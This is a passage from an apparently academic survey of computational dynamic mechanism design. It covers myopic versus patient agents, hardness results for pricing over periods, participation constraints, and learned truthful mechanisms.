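The problem is much easier when the agent is myopic, because his later utility does not enter his constraints. The designer's best mechanism then needs to depend on the past only through the previous type and action. She can work backwards from the last period, solving a one-period problem for each combination of previous type and action and adding her own later utility to the value of each action. Computing time grows only linearly with the number of periods.

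In the two-period example, a designer facing a myopic buyer can treat both reports alike in the first period and supply only buyers who reported high in the second. This yields 0.15, more than the 0.114 she gets with a patient buyer, who would anticipate the plan and always report high.

The same method works when a new agent arrives in each period. In *Optimal Sequential Assignment with Capacity Constrained Verification* (2026), a designer decides which candidate gets a position and can verify only a limited number of them. Each candidate is present for only one period, so his incentive constraints do not link one state to another, and backward induction gives the optimal mechanism.

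### Tests on random problems

Zhang and Conitzer tested their algorithms on randomly generated problems without payments. They drew the designer's value for each action and type uniformly between 0 and 1, and the transition probabilities at random. The agent's values mixed the designer's values with independent random numbers, and a correlation parameter η set the mixture, from 1 (identical interests) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (exactly opposed). Each result is an average over ten random problems, expressed as a share of what the designer would get if the agent always told the truth.

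| Problem size | Interests | Plan that assumes honesty | Optimal truthful mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 types, 2 actions, various horizons | opposed | about 75% | about 95% |
| 2 types, 2 actions, various horizons | unrelated | about 85% | about 95% |
| Largest numbers of types and actions, 2 periods | opposed | below 20% | about 70% |

With unrelated interests, the plan that assumes honesty earned about 50 percent in the largest problems. When interests are opposed, a patient agent's reports are useless to the designer, as in the MAX-SAT proof, so the 95 percent in those rows is what she can earn while ignoring him. In the smallest problems, there is little to gain from private information.

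The designer did better with a myopic agent when the correlation between their interests was below about −0.25, and better with a patient one otherwise, even if their interests were mildly opposed. Each point uses only ten random draws, and random transitions do not resemble the strongly persistent incomes and tastes of most applications.

### Selling one item per period

Papadimitriou, Pierrakos and colleagues (2014), in *On the Complexity of Dynamic Mechanism Design*, had already found that a much simpler problem is hard if the designer cannot use lotteries. In that problem, a company sells a customer one phone now and another in three years. The customer knows what the first phone is worth to him but has only a probability distribution for the value of the second. The mechanism must satisfy ex post participation.

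Without lotteries, the best mechanism has a simple form. The customer reports his value for the first phone, and the company quotes a price for each phone based on that report. But finding the best prices is NP-hard, even with one customer and two periods.

The proof starts from another standard hard problem, finding the largest set of points in a network with no direct link between any two of them. Each point becomes a possible first value, with two candidate pairs of prices, one more profitable than the other. The distributions of second values are chosen so that two linked first values cannot both have the more profitable pair, since a buyer with one of them would then misreport. The highest revenue therefore determines the size of the largest unlinked set.

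The problem becomes easy if the two values are independent or if the number of possible first values is fixed. It also becomes easy if the company can use lotteries over prices, and the company may then earn far more. In some cases, the ratio of the best revenue with lotteries to the best revenue without them grows at least as fast as the cube root of the logarithm of the highest possible value.

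Papadimitriou and colleagues extend the linear program to any number of periods and a fixed number of independent bidders. The program's size is polynomial in the number of types, but a type in their model is a whole sequence of values, so the number of types usually grows exponentially with the number of periods. Starting from the last period, the program computes a bidder's best continuation after every combination of true and reported values. Checking only single lies after truthful reports would not be enough, because a bidder's next value may depend on all his earlier ones.

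### When the agent can only leave

To see how much of the difficulty comes from private information, suppose both sides can see the current state but the agent may quit at any time. *Efficient Algorithms for Planning with Participation Constraints* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2022) gives an exact algorithm for this problem that runs in polynomial time even for long horizons.

The designer still has to remember the past. Suppose a customer learns whether staying with a service for the coming year will cost him 1 or nothing, which are equally likely. At the end of the year, the company can either give him a discount worth 1 or keep that 1. If it remembers which customers had the costly year, it can give the discount only to them and keep 0.5 per customer on average. If it does not, it must give everyone the discount to stop the customers with the costly year from leaving.

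The past matters only through the onward utility the designer owes the agent, which is the promised utility of the insurance contracts. For each state, a curve gives the highest onward utility the designer can get for each level of onward utility she leaves the agent. The curve can have exponentially many straight segments, so the algorithm computes only the points it needs, working backwards from the last state. Lotteries make the curve concave, so a binary search over its slope can find each point. Without lotteries, the problem is again NP-hard.

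When types are private and persistent, as in the insurance contracts with persistent income, one number is not enough to summarize the past. It is enough if every lie is revealed by the next period. *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023) assumes that both sides learn the full state and history at the end of each period. For any ε, its algorithm finds a policy within ε of the designer's optimum in time polynomial in 1/ε. The approximation affects only the designer's utility, and truthful reporting is still exactly optimal. If the designer also has to learn the transition probabilities from experience, the incentives hold only approximately.

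*Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (2024) uses a single promise in the same way for an agent whose behaviour the designer influences with payments. It also finds an approximately optimal policy in polynomial time.

### Restricted and learned mechanisms

A designer with a large problem can search within a smaller class of mechanisms that are all truthful. *Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings* (Curry, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) uses a generalisation of the pivot mechanism. The designer gives each agent a weight and each action in each state a bonus, then chooses the plan with the highest total of weighted values and bonuses. Each agent pays for his effect on the others' weighted values and on the bonuses. Truth-telling is exactly optimal for any weights and bonuses, so the designer can adjust them by trial and error to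 raise revenue.

In one test, the designer sold identical items one after another to bidders who each wanted one, with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With three bidders and three items, the ordinary pivot mechanism earned nothing, because no bidder took an item from another. The best adjusted mechanism earned 0.72 by sometimes withholding an item, which works like a reserve price. With four bidders and still three items, the adjustment raised revenue from 0.60 to 0.91, but with five bidders and two items it raised revenue by less than 1 percent.

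The exact guarantee depends on the strong simplifying assumption that agents report all their values once, at the start, and learn nothing afterwards that they could hide. The truth-telling constraints therefore apply only to that one report, even though the mechanism makes decisions over time.

*Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (2026) also keeps truthfulness exact by restricting the class of allocation rules. The planner divides a budget among agents with private demands and chooses each allocation from a finite grid. The agents know the grid, which changes which lies would benefit them. The planner therefore optimises only over rules that are truthful on the grid, rather than rounding a rule designed for all possible amounts.

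Other methods search more widely and enforce truthfulness by training. In *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) turn the design problem into a game in which one player chooses the mechanism and the other looks for the most profitable lie. As the two learn from repeated play, the mechanism converges to the optimal truthful one. In their benchmark games, this was typically more than ten times faster than linear programming. They also trained neural networks to design a sequential auction. If training stops before the mechanism converges, some lies may still be profitable.

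*Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games* (2025) trains a second set of networks to find profitable deviations and adds a penalty to the training objective whenever they find one. The resulting mechanism is only approximately truthful, and training will not remove a profitable lie that these networks miss.

Small errors in the incentives can matter. In the earlier example with a continuum of types, an error of 0.01 in the buyer's payoffs could make it worthwhile for him to misstate his first value by up to 0.09.
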